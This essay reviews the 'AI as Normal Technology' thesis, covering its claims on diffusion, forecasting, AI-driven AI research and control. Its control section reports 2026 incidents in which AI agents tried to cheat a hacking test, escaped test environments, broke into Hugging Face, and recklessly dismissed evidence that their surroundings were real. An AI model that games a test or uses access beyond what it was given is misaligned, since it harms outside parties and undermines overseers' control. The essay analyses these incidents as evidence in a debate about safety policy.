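By November 2026, the authors were also arguing against people who want to protect existing institutions from AI. When Kapoor and colleagues launched the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), they described its outlook with a two-by-two chart. The vertical axis shows how seriously someone takes AI's potential to transform society, and the horizontal axis shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects.

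Kapoor and colleagues put people who expect superintelligence to overwhelm every bottleneck at the top left. This group includes many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics, who focus on slowing capabilities. People at the bottom right treat today's professions, organisations and rules as fixed, and insist that technology fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues think this group is good at identifying bottlenecks but too ready to defend them. They cite resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. They place STABL at the top right, with those who take both the technology and the bottlenecks seriously.

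Kapoor and colleagues take their own example from medicine. When someone predicts that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, a defender of existing institutions may reply that clinical trials take years and end the discussion there. Kapoor and colleagues want to go on to ask whether computer simulations or different regulation could make testing faster. In the invented example, shortening the trials from eight years to five would save three years, as much as AI saved in discovery.

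This is a change of emphasis more than a reversal, since the Knight First Amendment Institute essay had already called for rules that help useful technology spread. But it creates a difficulty for the framework, because the authors count on outside limits to keep AI's effects gradual and give people time to respond, and they now want to loosen some of those limits. Drug trials, for example, stop dangerous drugs as well as delaying good ones, and the chart doesn't show which delays are worth keeping.

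## What evidence would count against the framework, and what does it show?

Narayanan and Kapoor have made two statements about evidence that are hard to reconcile. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they wrote that they had tried to make predictions that would show whether AI was behaving like a normal technology. In September, when they announced the new name in AI as Normal Technology, they told readers not to find the thesis more convincing because GPT-5 had disappointed them, or less convincing if someone announced a breakthrough the next day. They added that the core of the thesis was its account of how technology comes to affect society, rather than any specific effect.

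The advice about GPT-5 makes sense, since Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects however fast capabilities improve. But a critic could fairly ask what would change their minds. When the AI 2027 team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would look pretty much like 2025. They declined to give a scenario for 2035 or 2045 when pressed, because they think such forecasts only make sense to people who already expect superintelligence.

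A fair test of the framework has to cover what happens after a capability exists. Narayanan and Kapoor came close to proposing one in the announcement. They run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks), and they planned to turn it into an early warning system for agents that could transform a field. They wrote that agents crossing such a threshold would test their claims about non-technical barriers much more severely. Suppose agents could do most of a junior lawyer's work. It would be strong evidence against the thesis if law firms then reorganised within a year, and strong evidence for it if they had changed little after five years.

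There is some evidence that AI's capabilities can develop as predicted while its effects on society do not. In 2021 Kokotajlo published a forecast, *What 2026 looks like*. Narayanan and Kapoor thought its technical predictions had proved eerily accurate but its predictions about society were mostly in the wrong direction, and Kokotajlo conceded this in a podcast.

Narayanan also seems to have named a test of his own. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a commenter reported that Narayanan would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. The report is secondhand, and the condition is loosely defined. It is also hard to reconcile with the September advice, because a working assistant is the sort of breakthrough that was not supposed to matter.

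### How fast is AI spreading?

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that general-purpose technologies spread "over decades, not years". They predicted that slow diffusion would remain the norm wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence came from the predictive software they had studied under the newsletter's old name. They had listed about 50 ways organisations use machine learning to make decisions about individuals, including by predicting crime or the mistreatment of children. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods and a small set of facts, and none used the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. They attributed this largely to safety, since complex models are harder to check before use. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, for example, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of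 cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, the kind of leakage the two had found in research on civil war.

AI as Normal Technology reports that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, less than 1 per cent of its users used them on any given day. It also cites a survey in which a majority of American doctors said they used AI, but notes that much of that use was mundane, such as transcribing dictated notes. About 12 per cent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2023.

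The figure for thinking models is weaker evidence than it looks. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves noted that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. If a product change could raise use that much, the obstacle was a menu that few people opened rather than a habit that would take decades to change.

They had a stronger case against a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, far faster than other well-known services. Instagram, Facebook and Twitter are of little use until a person's friends join, Spotify was at first open only by invitation, and Netflix charged a subscription for a limited catalogue. Two months is also too short for anyone to have rearranged their work around a chatbot. They pointed out that ChatGPT had apparently grown to only 200 million users a year later, but that slowdown did not last, and more than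 a billion people now use AI.

Revenue is better evidence of rapid diffusion than user counts. Trying a free chatbot costs nothing, but a company that renews a contract has presumably found some use for the product. AI companies' revenue has grown very quickly. But a company can buy AI for every employee without changing how it makes decisions, and a few heavy users, such as software firms, can account for much of the spending.

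These figures show that many people try AI quickly, but not that organisations rearrange their work around it as fast. The record of predictive software suggests that organisations move more slowly than that where mistakes have serious consequences. Four years after the release of ChatGPT, it is too early to check a prediction about decades.

### Can AI out-forecast people?

The prediction about forecasting is much easier to test. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI would not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They reasoned that chance plays a large part in such events, so no forecaster can avoid every error, and they thought good human forecasters were already close to the lowest possible error rate.

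The prediction's wording leaves some room for argument about what would refute it. Narayanan and Kapoor were most confident about teams, so an AI that beat individual people in a contest would not settle the question. A clean test would use only geopolitical questions and give the human team simple software. They also said it was unclear how much to allow for well-known human weaknesses, such as overconfidence, so a narrow win for AI might not count as meaningful.

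A series of contests would therefore be better evidence than any single result. If people are close to the limit, AI forecasters should level off at about the score of the best human teams. The prediction will have failed if AI forecasters instead score well above those teams and continue to do so, because that would mean people were never near the limit.

If the human team can use the best AI forecaster as one of its tools, no result can count against the prediction. In their reply to Alexander, the authors lean toward allowing this, since they count better AI as a gain for human forecasters. But the April wording allowed only simple automated tools, and the prediction is worth testing only if they keep to that wording.

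They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, which is harder to test. They complained in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that participants in existing tests had too little to lose. In one study, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others stood to give up a £20 bonus to charity, though people often give to charity willingly. The complaint is reasonable, but it also means those tests can't support the prediction. Experimenters could hardly ask participants to seriously harm themselves, so this part of the framework may stay untested for a long time.

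### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect "external bottlenecks" to keep recursive self-improvement (RSI) from leading to superintelligence. They also wrote in AI as Normal Technology that the field was "nowhere close" to RSI. In April they had expected AI's role in AI research to grow gradually, with no sudden start to self-improvement.

Agents have since become good at some of that research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) list several tasks on which agents have beaten human experts, such as improving the training of small language models and using weaker models to train stronger ones. They also note that in July 2026 OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model, saving researchers several weeks. OpenAI's 81-page document on the model's abilities and risks does not mention this contribution.

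"Nowhere close" now looks too strong. This kind of help fits the gradual increase the authors expected, but it would also fit the early part of the loop in AI 2027. However, agents have beaten experts only on tasks where a program can check the answer.

Narayanan and Kapoor think research also depends on work that no program can check, such as choosing a hypothesis or recognising a dead end. They and a large group of colleagues tested whether agents could do this work. They chose two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, and gave the central question of each to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model credit, additional computing power for experiments and full web access. Those researchers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

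Kirgis and colleagues chose this design because the alternatives have known faults. Benchmarks can only score tasks with checkable answers. Anonymous peer review can assess open-ended work, but when NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. A developer can also submit many machine-written papers and announce only the one that is accepted.

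Both agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers failed. Reviewers gave them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Originality was the strongest point, at 3 and 2 out of 4, and the agents had proposed directions close to those of the original researchers. But they dismissed these ideas after trying them on small or artificial datasets, and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. The agents had other AI tools review their drafts dozens of times and never received an acceptance. They usually responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. Each run ended with hours remaining and more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

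The reviewers knew that a machine had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. They had also spent months on work that the agents had six days to do, although agents that stop early might not have used more time well. Two papers are a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one company's software. The test is good evidence about the agents of mid-2026, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since, so it could go out of date quickly.

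The agents' earlier successes are compatible with this failure, because they came on tasks with checkable answers and the two papers had none. How much either result matters for RSI depends on how much of AI research is of each kind. Computer scientists use a formula called Amdahl's law for problems like this. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

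1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If agents do half of a project's work a hundred times faster, the project goes slightly less than twice as fast. If they do 95 per cent of it that fast, the project goes about 17 times as fast. A small share of work that agents can't speed up therefore limits an explosion, but each part of that share they learn to do makes a large difference. Nobody knows how large the share is today.

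The authors now treat recursive self-improvement (RSI) as more important than they once did. In September 2025 they explained that they had barely discussed RSI because their argument did not depend on it. In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues wrote "We take RSI seriously" and made measuring it the first research direction of their new organisation, STABL, to get early warning of its effects. They still expect progress to be uneven, and described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended tasks. Their deeper claim, that obstacles outside the laboratory would constrain even an AI that improved itself, has not been tested, because no AI is yet advanced enough to test it.

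### Is control as easy as they thought?

Narayanan and Kapoor made their boldest claim about safety in AI as Normal Technology's September 2025 announcement. They wrote that controlling AI without aligning it was possible, did not "even seem particularly hard", and needed no scientific breakthroughs.

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into outside systems during tests at several companies. In the best-known case, hundreds of OpenAI's agents taking a test of hacking ability got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to Lawfare, OpenAI said the agents were trying to cheat on the test, not to attack anyone. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. It had noticed the attack about five days before OpenAI publicly admitted that its models were responsible.

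Anthropic disclosed four cases of its own. It had told its models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company judged that the models' behavior was misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

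People who study these incidents disagree about what went wrong. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argued in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practice would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. She thought talk of rogue machines let OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful. Many AI safety researchers saw a failure of alignment that would get worse as agents became more capable. Alexander treated the case as alarming in *The Hugging Face Incident*, but he granted that a hacking test naturally encourages a model to hack, and that OpenAI had switched off some of the model's usual safeguards for the test and might have set up the test environment badly.

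Khlaaf's account supports the framework by implying that known methods of control work, but it also weakens the framework's claim about market forces. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay predicted that market forces would be the main thing keeping people in control, because badly controlled AI would make too many errors to be worth using. Narayanan and Kapoor gave the example of self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo had prospered while Cruise and Uber, which took more risks, had failed. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to avoid breaking into another company, but it still did not take adequate precautions.

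In September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) accepted much of this in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They wrote that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they had paid too little attention to the risks that arise while a company is developing and testing a model. The second admission matters because a year earlier they had summed up their whole thesis by saying that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. They added that they had underestimated how unevenly AI's abilities would grow, and so how soon it would become good at hacking.

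Kapoor and Narayanan still supported control. They argued that known methods would have stopped the Hugging Face break-in and that further spending on control would probably achieve more than further spending on alignment. But they no longer described control as easy and instead called it an unsolved problem. They were "cautiously optimistic" that it could keep pace with AI's abilities if companies and governments invested enough. They wanted AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also called for research on better methods, tools that put existing research into practice, and changes inside companies to make sure staff use them.

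They also claimed that the incidents supported one of their older ideas, which they call the continuity hypothesis. As they see it, dangerous behaviour became widely known while agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks, so society had a warning and reacted fiercely. This is a fair reading of the cases that came to light, but it can't account for any that didn't. In the Hugging Face case, the victim spotted the intrusion, and by Alexander's account OpenAI seems to have learned of its own agents' part in it several days later, which would make the early warning less useful.

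Narayanan presented the argument to a much larger audience in October, in The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). Klein introduced the framework as the view that AI is similar enough to earlier revolutionary technologies for people to have a road map for dealing with it. The episode's title repeats the distinction between intelligence and power on which the case for control rests. The summer's incidents make that distinction harder to apply, because an agent good enough at hacking can get access nobody gave it.

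Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, has concluded that the normal technology thesis should be rejected. The incidents are good evidence against the claim that AI is not particularly hard to control, which the authors no longer make in that form. They are much weaker evidence against the economic argument, because we can learn very little from a break-in during a test about how soon a hospital or law firm will change the way it works.
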